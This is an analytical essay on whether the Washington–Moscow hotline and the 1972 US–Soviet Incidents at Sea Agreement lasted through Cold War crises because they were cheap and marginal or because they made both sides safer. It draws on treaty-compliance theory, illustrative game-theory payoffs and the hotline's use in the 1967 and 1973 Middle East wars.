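# Whether Cold War risk-reduction measures survived crises because they were cheap and marginal

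## The hotline, the naval rules and the dispute over why they lasted

The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1963 so that their leaders could exchange written messages directly. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which sets rules for how their warships and naval aircraft behave near each other and brings the two navies together once a year to review what went wrong. Both are risk-reduction measures, meaning that they aim to prevent accidental or unwanted war without limiting the number or type of weapons. Both stayed in force through crises that halted other cooperation between the superpowers, and researchers disagree about why.

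### The hotline

In October 1962 the United States found that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for about two weeks the two countries were close to war. President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes the exchange as slow and sometimes confused. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended.

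Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, seems to have taken about half a day to get from one government to the other. Its heading shows that a messenger brought it to the American embassy at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time and that the text went to the White House at 9:15 p.m., probably Washington time. On 28 October Khrushchev broadcast a message to Kennedy. Kennedy began his answer, in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), by saying that he was replying at once "even though the official text has not yet reached me".

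Miller traces the idea of a direct link to 1958, before the Cuban crisis, but nothing came of it then. In July 1962 the Soviet Union itself proposed better communications between heads of government, but it would not separate that proposal from its plan for general disarmament, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. After the crisis, on 12 December 1962, the United States presented the Geneva disarmament conference with a list of measures that the two sides could adopt separately, including a link between capitals. Moscow accepted the link on 5 April 1963, which Miller says Washington had not expected. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June, and it was their first bilateral arms control agreement.

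The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) is short. In FAS's copy, the main text provides for the link's use "in time of emergency" and requires each government only to keep its own end working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. It does not require a leader to send or answer a message. The rest is an annex on equipment, codes and costs.

The hotline began as a pair of teletype terminals, machines that print typed messages, and there was never a red telephone. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* lists the cable's route as running through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* reports that the line opened on 30 August 1963 and that the American terminal was in the Pentagon, not the White House. Each side tested the line every hour. The news agency AFP reports that the Americans often sent trivia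 such as baseball scores in these tests, while the Russians preferred passages from their classic literature.

The two governments have since upgraded the link several times. On 30 September 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, which came into service in January 1978. On 17 July 1984 they agreed to add facsimile machines, which were working by 1986 and let leaders send maps and drawings as well as text. According to FAS, the governments updated the 1984 accord through an exchange of notes in 1988. Miller reports that a dedicated computer network for email followed at the start of 2008.

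### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The second measure grew out of the behaviour of the two navies. In the 1960s the Soviet fleet, until then mostly a coastal force, began to sail the world's oceans, where it met the American fleet. Ships bumped each other, aircraft passed close by, and both sides made threatening movements, according to FAS. In March 1968 the United States proposed talks. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, which again surprised Washington, according to *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012), a study from the US National Defense University.

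Once the talks began, naval staffs negotiated the agreement quickly, in two nine-day sessions, the first in Moscow in October 1971 and the second in Washington in May 1972. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes the speed to how practical the discussions were. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement during the Moscow summit, and it entered into force the same day, 25 May 1972, as the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972) shows.

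The rules require ships and aircraft to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and refrain from mock attacks. Complaints go through the naval attachés, the officers each navy posts to the other's capital, and the annual review takes up whatever they have not settled. The first review, in Washington in May 1973, produced a protocol in which each side promised not to stage mock attacks on the other's non-military ships. The agreement does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

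### The crises they outlasted

Four episodes recur in arguments about these measures.

- **October 1973, war in the Middle East.** The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might send troops, and Washington raised the readiness of its forces.
- **December 1979, Afghanistan.** The Soviet army invaded a neighbouring state.
- **1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007.** Soviet forces shot down the airliner west of Sakhalin Island.
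- **December 1983, the break in arms talks.** Negotiations on medium-range missiles, on long-range nuclear weapons and on conventional forces in Europe all collapsed.

The last of these is the clearest contrast. Carde (1984), a US Navy commander, wrote in *Counterforce Deadlock* a few months later that the collapse had brought arms control negotiations to a complete stop. The talks on new hotline equipment continued. According to FAS, the first round was in Moscow in August 1983, the month before the airliner went down, and the second was in Washington in January 1984, the month after the other talks broke off. Two more rounds followed, and the agreement was signed in July.

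### Two readings

A sceptic would argue that the hotline and the naval agreement lasted because either government would have gained little by leaving them. Closing the hotline would have saved the expense of running a telegraph line, but it would have removed a way to reach the other side that a leader was free to ignore anyway. Leaving the naval agreement would have let a government's ships risk collisions again, but the other side's ships could then have done the same. Neither measure reduced the number of missiles or ships on either side, and the naval rules excluded encounters between submarines at the United States' insistence. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes a more general version of this argument. It holds that states mostly sign treaties that demand only modest departures from what they would have done without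 one, so that even unpunished cheating would bring almost no benefit. It calls such treaties shallow in their "depth of cooperation", and compares the states that sign them to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it has chosen easy pieces. On this reading, a crisis strains only agreements that restrict what a government wants to do, so it gave neither side a reason to abandon these two.

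A defender of the measures can argue that they lasted because they made both sides safer. Redden and Saunders argue that the 1972 naval agreement came about probably mainly because both governments had come to fear that an incident at sea could grow into a wider war, even a nuclear one, though they grant that the evidence does not allow a precise weighting. Each side also had intelligence ships and aircraft within the other's reach, so each had something to protect. A crisis increases such dangers, which makes measures against them more valuable to both sides than in calm years. A review of a history of the naval agreement, published by Air University, the US Air Force's college, says that navies can cooperate "not just despite broader political tensions but also because of them". Miller calls the hotline an insurance policy, and such a measure can be worth having even if it requires little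 of either side. Moscow also resisted both measures before agreeing to them, which would be odd if they had required nothing and had no substance. It accepted the hotline after the Cuban scare, and the naval talks after its own fleet had grown large enough to get into trouble far from home.

Defenders and sceptics can agree that the measures were cheap and did some good. They disagree about whether low cost is enough to explain why the measures lasted. Sceptics also extend the argument of Downs and colleagues by applying it to the hotline. That argument concerned treaties that cut back mutually harmful behaviour, such as raising tariffs or building up arms. Downs and colleagues set the hotline apart from these treaties, while allowing that it may be valuable.

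In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warnings about serious AI incidents. The hotline and the naval rules are standard precedents for such measures, so the reason they lasted matters to designers of AI agreements. If the sceptic is right, these precedents show that rivals will keep promises that require little of them, but give no reason to expect rivals to keep more demanding ones.

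### What it means to survive

To say that a measure survived a crisis can mean at least four different things, and the record differs from one to the next.

The least demanding test of survival is whether an agreement remains in legal force, and both measures pass it. But neither government has to do anything to keep an agreement in force, so passing is weak evidence for either reading. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* marked the naval agreement's fiftieth anniversary in 2022, when Russia was at war in Ukraine and the agreement was still in force.

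Holding meetings requires more, since officers have to travel and meet the other side while their governments are quarrelling. This test applies only to the naval agreement, because it has an annual review. In the spring of 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy's leadership considered postponing the review by ninety days. The Pentagon's civilian officials did not approve the delay, and Winkler reports that the delegation went to Moscow in May, though it declined the more lavish entertainment outside the capital. The reviews of 1981, 1982 and 1983 also took place.

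The annual reviews were interrupted in 1985, so accounts that describe them as unbroken are wrong. That March a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed Major Arthur Nicholson, a US Army officer, and the Pentagon announced that it would cut the social side of the coming review because Moscow had neither apologised nor paid compensation. The Soviet delegation then stayed at home. It was the first time that the two navies had not met on schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*, which also quotes the State Department as saying that both sides still thought the talks important and would look for another date. An editorial in the same paper, *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, blamed the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, for acting over the Navy's protests. The agreement remained legally in force that summer even though the meeting did not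 take place. The U.S. Naval Institute mentions later breaks of several years, although the two sides met as recently as July 2017.

An emergency line can work perfectly and be tested every hour, yet go unused in a crisis because leaders choose other channels or none. The hotline carried messages during the 1973 war and after the invasion of Afghanistan, though some were warnings more than reassurances. A government uses the naval agreement by lodging a complaint through it and getting a response. After the loss of the Korean airliner, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels working to recover it, and the United States protested through the agreement's procedure. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) quotes the commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that the harassment then stopped.

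Upgrading is the hardest of the four to attribute to inertia, because it takes new negotiation and new money. The hotline has a better record of upgrades than the naval agreement. The two sides agreed to add facsimile in 1984, during the worst stretch of relations on the list above, when they could have left the old arrangement alone. A sceptic may still answer that facsimile machines were cheap. The naval agreement's protocol of May 1973 does not show the same commitment under strain, since the two sides signed it five months before the first of the four crises.

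## Defining cheap, marginal and shallow, and what each reading predicts

A measure is cheap if a party gives up little money, freedom of action or military advantage to adopt it. It is marginal if it makes little difference to the danger it addresses. A measure can be either without being the other. Facsimile machines were cheap, for example, but that doesn't show they were marginal. A sceptic who dismisses the hotline and the naval rules as cheap and marginal has to show both things separately, and the best-known sceptical argument bears on only one of them.

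### Where the sceptical argument comes from

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were arguing against researchers they called the managerial school. Its leading members were Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, who taught public policy there. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this by counting cases. For example, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

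They give reasons for the assumption. Governments have limited time for decisions, so they do not reassess the advantages and disadvantages of every treaty each year. Officials follow established rules by habit, and one who wants to break a treaty must persuade reluctant colleagues. States can also refuse to sign treaties that do not suit them. On this view, sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful use. When a state fails to comply, the managerial school usually blames unclear wording, a lack of means, or social and economic changes beyond the state's control. It recommends better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing.

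Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but they object to the conclusion that more ambitious treaties could also do without enforcement. In their example, a school board member decides that rehearsals do not matter because her district's orchestras, which cut rehearsals by 75 percent, make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that kept its music budget. She could not tell from the count whether her orchestras had switched from Mahler to easier music by Haydn. If states likewise avoid treaties they would be tempted to break, their good record is little evidence of how they would behave under a harder one.

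A fair comparison therefore needs a measure of difficulty, and "depth of cooperation" is meant to provide one. Ideally, a treaty's depth would be the share it captures of the benefits of perfect cooperation in its area. Since nobody knows what a perfect treaty would achieve, Downs and colleagues instead use how far states depart from what they would otherwise have done, and call a treaty shallow if that departure is small. They suggest estimating what states would have done without the treaty from conditions when it was signed, or from the trend in the years before.

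They call the estimate crude, and it makes agreements look shallower than they are in areas where there is little scope for cooperation. A telegraph link requires almost no policy change from either government, yet it may achieve most of what any such link could.

An agreement's depth can also change after it is signed. Downs and colleagues give the example of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. It required little at first, because neither side had the technology or the budget for a large system, and it probably required more as the technology improved. The depth of rules on naval behaviour could change within weeks. Keeping clear of the other fleet may be no sacrifice until a crisis, when an admiral would like to drive that fleet away.

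### Why deeper agreements need heavier punishment

The argument rests on a model in which two states repeatedly face a prisoner's dilemma when they set tariffs on each other's goods. Interest groups reward each government for protecting domestic industry, so each gains from a high tariff whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both tariffs were low.

In the worked example, each state charges a tariff of 100 percent if there is no treaty. A treaty cuts both tariffs equally. If either state cheats, both return to 100 percent for a fixed number of periods, and this return is the punishment. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating for one period, and *B* what the treaty is worth to it per period compared with having no treaty. A punishment lasting *T* periods deters cheating if

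*G* ≤ *B* × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

where δ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit received next period. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent. The sum in brackets is then about 1.85 for a punishment of two periods, and 19 for one that never ends. Under this kind of punishment, a treaty cannot hold if one period of cheating is worth more than nineteen times what the treaty brings in a period.

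Larger tariff cuts raise both sides of the inequality, but the temptation rises faster than the benefit. A 5 percent cut needs two periods of punishment. Even the threat of a permanent return to the old tariffs can sustain a cut of at most 37.19 percent, which would leave each tariff at about 63 percent. These exact figures depend on the payoffs the researchers chose and are not estimates of real trade. The general result is that deeper agreements need heavier punishments.

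Downs (1998) later looked for this pattern in real treaties and reported, in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement in a set of environmental agreements with many members. The association is strong, but these agreements are quite different from a telegraph line between two nuclear-armed rivals.

An agreement can be enforced even if its text contains no penalties. As Downs and colleagues point out, both superpowers probably knew that a dramatic breach of an arms agreement would lead the other side to retaliate in kind. A government could also punish a breach in other ways, such as withdrawing some of its diplomats or halting an unrelated negotiation, as long as the cheat loses at least as much as it gained.

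### What the argument leaves open

Downs and colleagues set the hotline apart because, they write, some agreements of this kind, "however valuable", "do not directly regulate an arms output" such as the number or location of weapons (reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg 2006, *International Law and International Relations*). The article's appendix lists the Incidents at Sea Agreement among American agreements without assessing its depth.

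The article also grants that shallow agreements are not bad in themselves and may have large benefits in absolute terms. It warns about later treaties, which would give states stronger reasons to cheat. The claim that the hotline and the naval rules achieved little needs separate evidence.

The defenders' argument has a similar gap, because a good record of compliance does not show that a measure worked. Chayes and Chayes mention the International Whaling Convention, whose members kept fully to their quotas, but the quotas were too high and the whale population crashed.

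### Agreements that need no punishment

The tariff model describes a prisoner's dilemma, but many international problems have a different structure. In a coordination game, each side wants to follow a common rule once it expects the other to. Downs says enforcement is "not relevant" in such games, because neither side can gain by breaking the rule alone. His examples are rules for international bank transfers, emergencies at sea, and notification of nuclear accidents. He also expects such agreements to come early in a relationship, when mistrust is high, because neither side has to worry about the other cheating.

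In a simple case, two ships meet head-on and each can turn right or left. The table below uses invented numbers, with a safe passage worth 0 to each ship and a collision worth −200. The first number in each cell is ship A's result and the second is ship B's.

**A coordination game: which way to turn**

| | B turns right | B turns left |
|---|---|---|
| **A turns right** | 0, 0 | −200, −200 |
| **A turns left** | −200, −200 | 0, 0 |

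If each captain expects the other to turn right, neither has any reason to turn left. The rule "turn right" is as cheap as a measure can be, because it needs no inspectors or penalties and a captain gives up nothing by following it. Without the rule, two captains who guess at random will collide half the time, and each will lose 100 on average per meeting. The rule is not marginal, because it removes that whole loss.

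Sailors have long worked under rules of this kind. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* includes the international collision regulations of 1972. These apply to American, Russian and Chinese vessels and require a proper look-out and a safe speed.

A rule can also be marginal because both sides would have done the same thing without it. Stein (1990), in the chapter *Realism, Liberalism, and Strategic Choice*, describes a "no-conflict situation", in which each side's best choice, whatever the other does, is also the one the other side wants it to make. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, calls this harmony and distinguishes it from cooperation. If the American and Soviet navies would have kept apart anyway, an agreement to do so added nothing.

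Harmony is hard to distinguish from coordination using a record of good behaviour, because no one has a reason to cheat in either case. They differ in what would have happened without the agreement. Telling them apart therefore means asking whether urgent messages would have reached the other leader in time without the hotline, and how the ships would have behaved without the naval rules.

### When harassment pays

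Captains do not always want to avoid each other's ships. Suppose the two ships have room to pass safely, but one captain is considering cutting across the other's bow to disrupt an exercise or drive off an intelligence ship. Assume that each act of harassment brings a gain of 3 to the harasser's side and a loss of 4 to the victim, and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a collision, in which each side again loses 200. The collision risk adds an expected loss of 2 for each side.

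**A prisoner's dilemma: whether to harass**

| | B keeps clear | B harasses |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps clear** | 0, 0 | −6, 1 |
| **A harasses** | 1, −6 | −5, −5 |

Ship A does better by harassing whether B keeps clear (1 rather than 0) or harasses (−5 rather than −6). The same is true for B, so both harass and get −5, although each would get 0 if both kept clear.

The captains of two warships on converging courses can face both problems in the same few minutes. They need a shared expectation about how to pass, which is a coordination problem, and either may also gain by crowding the other. Each may want the other to give way, though both would rather give way than collide, as in the game of Chicken. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, notes that most game theorists treat Chicken as coordination with conflicting interests, although a prominent work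 on international relations groups it with the prisoner's dilemma.

Fearon thinks scholars should stop sorting each problem into one game or the other, because states usually have to bargain over which agreement to adopt and then make sure everyone keeps it. Very few agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, are largely self-enforcing. The naval agreement involved both bargaining and enforcement. The American refusal to include submarines was part of the bargaining over terms, while the complaints procedure and the annual review dealt with what ships did afterwards.

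The design of an agreement may show what its signatories were worried about. Abbott (1993), in *Trust but Verify*, hypothesizes that states tend to shape their agreements to fit their strategic situation. The hotline memorandum contains no procedure for complaints, which suggests that neither side expected the other to gain by breaking it. The two navies wanted a way to raise violations and wanted to meet every year. This is only a hint that the signatories expected some deliberate cheating, because officers also need to clear up honest misunderstandings.

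With the invented numbers for the mixed case, a side gains 1 by harassing a ship that keeps clear, and mutual restraint is worth 5 more per round than mutual harassment. At a discount factor of 0.95, the fear of a single round of retaliation is enough to deter both sides from harassment. The naval rules could therefore be a prisoner's dilemma and still last without formal penalties, so long as the temptation to harass was small.

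If the reward for harassment rises from 3 to 7, deterring it takes six rounds of retaliation. At 7.8, even permanent retaliation would not deter it. A crisis could raise the reward by making it more valuable to push the other fleet out of an area.

A crisis could also strengthen the naval rules. Suppose the reward is again 3, but the loss from a collision doubles to 400 because an accident might now start a war. Harassing a ship that keeps clear then brings a net loss of 1, so neither side wants to do it even without a threat of retaliation. Whether a crisis strains or strengthens the rules depends on whether the reward for harassment or the expected loss from an accident changes more. The sceptic who claims that crises gave neither side a reason to leave the agreement is assuming that the reward stayed low.

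Pure coordination agreements also carry some risk. Downs acknowledges in a footnote that a state whose relative power has grown might break one to renegotiate it on better terms. This was plausible for the naval agreement, since the Soviet fleet was growing when it began.

### How a small effect can be worth a lot

The rule about turning right removes an entire danger. Nobody claims that the hotline does the same, but with so much at stake, it could be valuable even if it made a difference in only one crisis out of many. Miller's study for the Stanley Center (2020) argues that fast messages could let a government explain a sudden military movement before the other side misreads it. If war breaks out anyway, they could also help the two sides agree on limits, a point Miller takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling.

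Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental nuclear war that would kill 100 million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that a direct link costs $5 million a year to run.

| Share of the danger that the link removes | Yearly chance of war with the link | Expected lives saved per year | Cost per expected life saved |
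|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0 | No benefit |
| One part in 10,000 | 0.09999% | 10 | $500,000 |
| One part in 20 | 0.095% | 5,000 | $1,000 |

A hotline that removes one part in 10,000 of the danger is marginal by any ordinary standard, but it is still a reasonable purchase. One that removes a twentieth is an extraordinary bargain, even though it leaves 95 percent of the danger in place. So a sceptic could be right that the hotline removed only a small part of the danger and still be wrong to conclude that it was hardly worth having.

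The arithmetic is not evidence that the real hotline saved anyone. The hotline might have had no effect, or it might have done harm by making leaders overconfident or by carrying a threat that the other side misread. With so much at stake, a small increase in the risk of war would matter as much as an equally small reduction.

The fact that no such war happened is also almost no evidence about the link. With these numbers, the chance of avoiding an accidental war for thirty years is about 97.0 percent without the link and 97.2 percent with the more effective version of it. The evidence has to come from what leaders and officers did with these measures.

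### What to look for

Both readings predict that the hotline and the naval agreement would stay in force. The habit of leaving settled decisions alone, which Chayes and Chayes emphasise, predicts it too. The readings differ on what happens when staying in becomes harder, for instance because domestic critics object to meeting the other side or because commanders want to use the pressure that the rules forbid. Governments should have walked away at those moments if the measures survived only because they were cheap, but should have accepted some difficulty to keep them if the measures made both sides safer.

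How hard the states bargained is a second kind of evidence. Fearon argues that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better terms. Hard bargaining can therefore be a sign that the terms mattered to them, though a government may also delay for unrelated reasons, as Moscow did when it tied better communications to general disarmament. Easy bargaining is ambiguous, because states can settle a coordination problem quickly even when the solution is very valuable.

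Upgrades and official praise also need careful interpretation. FAS's *Hotline* cites the agreements to modernise the link as evidence of its significance. They are stronger evidence if the upgrades fixed a weakness that worried users than if they only replaced old machines. *Beyond the Hotline*, a press article from the time of the Geneva arms talks, quotes Robert McNamara, a former US Secretary of Defense, who called better crisis management essential to reducing the risk of nuclear war. McNamara may well have been right, but speakers give up nothing by praising a measure in public. Private records from officials who had to choose between these measures and something else they wanted would be stronger evidence.

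**What each reading predicts**

| Evidence | If they lasted because they were cheap and marginal | If they lasted because both sides were safer with them | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions in negotiation | Neither side gave up anything it valued. | At least one side gave up something it wanted in order to get an agreement. | Coordination problems may need no concessions, however valuable the solution. |
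| Conduct | Ships and leaders behaved much as they would have without the measure. | Dangerous behaviour fell, most of all where the rules applied. | Relations may have improved for other reasons. |
| Use in crises | Leaders and officers ignored the measure, or used it only when nothing depended on it. | They turned to it when a misunderstanding was likely, and it changed what the other side did. | A message can be a threat, and a crisis may end well for other reasons. |
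| Upgrades | The two sides replaced old equipment when doing so was easy. | They spent money and effort to fix weaknesses, even in bad years. | New equipment may be cheap, and good rules may need no revision. |
| Reasons officials gave | In private, officials spoke of goodwill or publicity and saw little at stake. | In private as in public, they said that they feared accidents and misread signals. | Officials tend to praise agreements that they negotiated. |
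| Fate of other measures | Cheap measures lasted whether or not they were useful, and costly ones collapsed. | Useful measures often lasted even when they were costly, and useless ones lapsed even when they were cheap. | Measures that failed early, or that nobody agreed to, are easy to overlook. |

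## Testing the hotline: what it cost, how it was used and whether it helped

### What the line cost

The hotline was cheap. The first version printed 66 words a minute and ran for about 4,800 miles over leased cable and microwave links, according to *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* (Thacher, 1990), a US Army War College study. It was also easy to break. Newspapers reported that a Danish bulldozer driver cut the cable in 1965, that a Finnish farmer ploughed through the circuit, and that a thief stole twenty feet of cable without knowing what it was. The satellite circuits cost more because both countries needed new ground stations. Under the 1984 agreement, published by the U.S. Department of State, the United States supplied the facsimile machines for both ends and the Soviet Union paid for its own set. Desmond Ball, who studied the hotline in 1991 and wanted a better one, thought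 the costs "virtually insignificant" (quoted in Miller).

The hotline also had staffing costs. By the mid-1980s the American end had terminals in the Pentagon, a reserve command centre and the White House, with highly qualified translators on call, according to the White House's *Installation and Operation of the Direct Communications Link* (1985), a directive that was secret at the time. The directive also imposed a two-person rule to prevent accidental messages and made the Secretary of Defense responsible for the yearly running costs.

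The hotline hardly restricted what leaders could do, since the 1963 memorandum left them free to ignore messages or to lie in them. A separate agreement on nuclear accidents, which the two sides negotiated alongside the 1971 upgrade, was slightly more restrictive. Miller reports that it called on them to use the hotline to give notice of activities, such as missile launches, that the other side might misunderstand. Neither side gave away military secrets, because both kept their newest encryption devices out of the link.

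Some American officials in the early 1960s nevertheless thought they stood to lose from the hotline. Thacher reports that people in the State Department feared a president who could talk to the Soviet leader behind their backs, and that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks. The sceptic is right that the hotline was cheap for the government as a whole, but it threatened the influence of particular departments.

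The hotline's speed also carried a risk. Its designers chose text over a telephone so that leaders would have time to translate a message, consult their advisers and think. But two leaders writing to each other every half hour can still act before hearing from the diplomats and intelligence officers who know more than they do. Miller points out that the hotline can temporarily cut most of the government and the military out of the flow of information. Something like this happened the first time leaders used it in earnest.

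### The Six-Day War

In May 1967 the Soviet Union passed Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. Egypt expelled the UN force from the Sinai Peninsula, moved its own army in and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Israel attacked on 5 June. The war could have drawn in both superpowers, since the United States backed Israel and the Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria.

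*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces how Moscow used the line before and during the fighting. Neither side used it from 12 May to 4 June. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged letters through ordinary diplomatic channels on 27 and 28 May, and Kosygin did not answer Johnson's plea that the two governments act in parallel. Even if the hotline existed only to prevent a war between the superpowers, a lack of need does not easily explain why they left it unused, because Kosygin's own letter had raised the possibility of a larger war.

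Between 5 and 10 June, Kosygin and Johnson exchanged nineteen messages. American operators also used the line to repeat a telegram from Secretary of State Dean Rusk, so some accounts count twenty. Kosygin began every exchange except one. Messages from Moscow averaged 99 words in Russian, and those from Washington averaged 167 in English.

The first message was not especially urgent. Rusk had already written to the Soviet foreign minister at 5:25 a.m. Washington time, and Kosygin's message arrived at 7:59, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on that morning. Simon and Simon find nothing in Kosygin's message that could not have waited a few hours. They suspect that the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, had approved a message prepared before the war began, because it mentioned only Israel and Egypt although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for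 hours. They think Moscow was stalling, but concede that the Soviet leaders may not have known how far the war had spread.

On 6 June the two governments acted more slowly than the hotline allowed. The Politburo settled its position overnight, but Kosygin's message went out ten hours later. Johnson took another five hours to reply, and by the time Moscow had his answer the two countries' ambassadors to the United Nations were already meeting in New York. A Soviet deputy foreign minister was in such a hurry to send new instructions that he rang New York on an open telephone line. The ambassadors worked out the cease-fire resolution.

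Kosygin then wrote to Johnson about the cease-fire, and accounts of what he meant differ. Simon and Simon read his message as a curt notice that Moscow had accepted the resolution, which Johnson already knew. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, was with Johnson that evening and later recalled that Kosygin wanted to get away from the resolution his own ambassador had accepted. The source note to Johnson's *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* includes Thompson's recollection and the timing of the reply. Johnson approved it at 7:45 p.m., operators sent it at 8:23, and Moscow received it at 8:28, so most of the delay came before transmission.

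The hotline worked better when Johnson used it to make a complaint. Egypt had accused the United States of taking part in the Israeli attack, and the Soviet press had repeated the charge. American diplomats protested in Moscow with little effect. Johnson then raised it on the hotline, pointing out that Kosygin knew where the American aircraft carriers were. Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that no American planes had joined the fighting, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. Because the diplomats' protests had achieved so little, this is unusually good evidence that the choice of channel mattered, although it is weakened by the fact that Kosygin had never believed the charge himself. He also failed to tell Johnson what the ships had reported, and American diplomats went on rebutting an accusation that Moscow had dropped.

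### The *Liberty* and the threat of 10 June

On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty* in the Mediterranean. The United States was about to send forces to the scene, and Soviet commanders might have concluded that it was entering the war. Johnson began a hotline exchange for the first time, telling Kosygin about the attack and explaining that the American forces were going only to investigate. Kosygin learned of the attack from this message. He passed the explanation on to Egypt, as Johnson had hoped, and told Johnson he had done so.

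The hotline's founders intended it for exchanges like this one, which the State Department cites in *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* as the occasion when the line proved useful. Washington was sending the same news through the embassies, so Moscow would have heard it later anyway. The value of the exchange depends on what Soviet or Egyptian commanders would have done before the embassy message arrived.

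Two days later Kosygin used the line to make a threat. Israel was still advancing into Syria despite three cease-fire resolutions, and the Soviet Union had just broken off diplomatic relations with Israel. Kosygin wrote that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military", and that a clash between the superpowers might end in "a grave catastrophe". Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, recalled that Johnson thought he had to take a tough stance and ordered the American Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

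But Kosygin had ended his message by asking for Johnson's views, and the two men exchanged six messages in a little over three hours. Johnson wrote that Israel had accepted the cease-fire and was about to stop, and he asked for help reaching the Syrian government because the United States no longer had an embassy in Damascus. He made no counter-threat on the hotline. Kosygin contacted Damascus and told Johnson he had done so. By the end of the day the fighting was dying down.

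Simon and Simon credit this mostly to the calm of the American decision-makers, and Miller adds that Israel had by then finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller also concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at one critical moment. That is fair but incomplete, because the decision to threaten came from an argument inside the Soviet leadership about how to save Syria, and a leader set on making a threat has other ways to deliver it. The day before, Moscow had issued a milder threat in a public statement. A private threat sent with a request for an answer is probably less dangerous than a public one, because either leader can back down privately.

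The hotline's speed also carried a risk that day, because leaders could act before slower channels brought them useful information. Moscow told Boris Sedov, a KGB officer at its Washington embassy, to find out informally how the Americans would react if Soviet forces intervened. Sedov sounded out Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official, over lunch, but by then the leaders had already dealt with the matter. If their exchange had gone badly that morning, Sedov's report of American resolve would have reached Moscow too late to restrain anyone.

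Simon and Simon conclude from this that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation, because leaders bargain clumsily in writing and still need ambassadors to settle the wording. They also find that Moscow treated the line as one of many diplomatic tools, with no special standing. They point to a summit two weeks after the war, where Kosygin turned down Johnson's suggestion of yearly meetings, saying Johnson could reach him by hotline whenever he liked.

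### The October war of 1973

Four years passed before anyone used the hotline again. In 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan, Henry Kissinger and an aide drafted a message to Moscow for President Richard Nixon. In his memoir, which Miller quotes, Kissinger wrote that the message was meant "to keep up the pressure".

In October 1973, after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, exchanged thirty messages. Only eight went by hotline, according to Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*. The other twenty-two went through ordinary diplomatic channels, which were faster by then. Just before the war, Kissinger had suggested that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, contact Moscow on the hotline to show that he had nothing to hide. Dobrynin telephoned through the White House switchboard instead.

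Brezhnev first used the hotline on 23 October, when Israel kept fighting after a cease-fire the superpowers had negotiated together. He complained of Israeli treachery and hinted that Washington knew more about it than he did. Nixon replied quickly, took responsibility for Israel's conduct and agreed to a second UN resolution. The leaders exchanged five hotline messages that day and then went back to their usual channels.

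On 24 October Brezhnev sent the most dangerous message of the war through channels other than the hotline. He proposed that the superpowers send a joint force to the Middle East, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. He waited eight hours for an answer, while the United States put its forces on higher alert. Two days later Nixon described part of their correspondence at a press conference. Late that evening Brezhnev used the hotline again. Nixon answered twice the next morning, and in the second message he reported that Israel had let a supply convoy through to a trapped Egyptian army.

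Sceptics can draw on this episode more easily than defenders, because at the moment of greatest danger the leaders had a working emergency line and communicated by other means. Defenders can answer, as the 2020 study argues, that Brezhnev returned to the hotline once he had stopped trusting the alternatives.

### Whether the line works through trust

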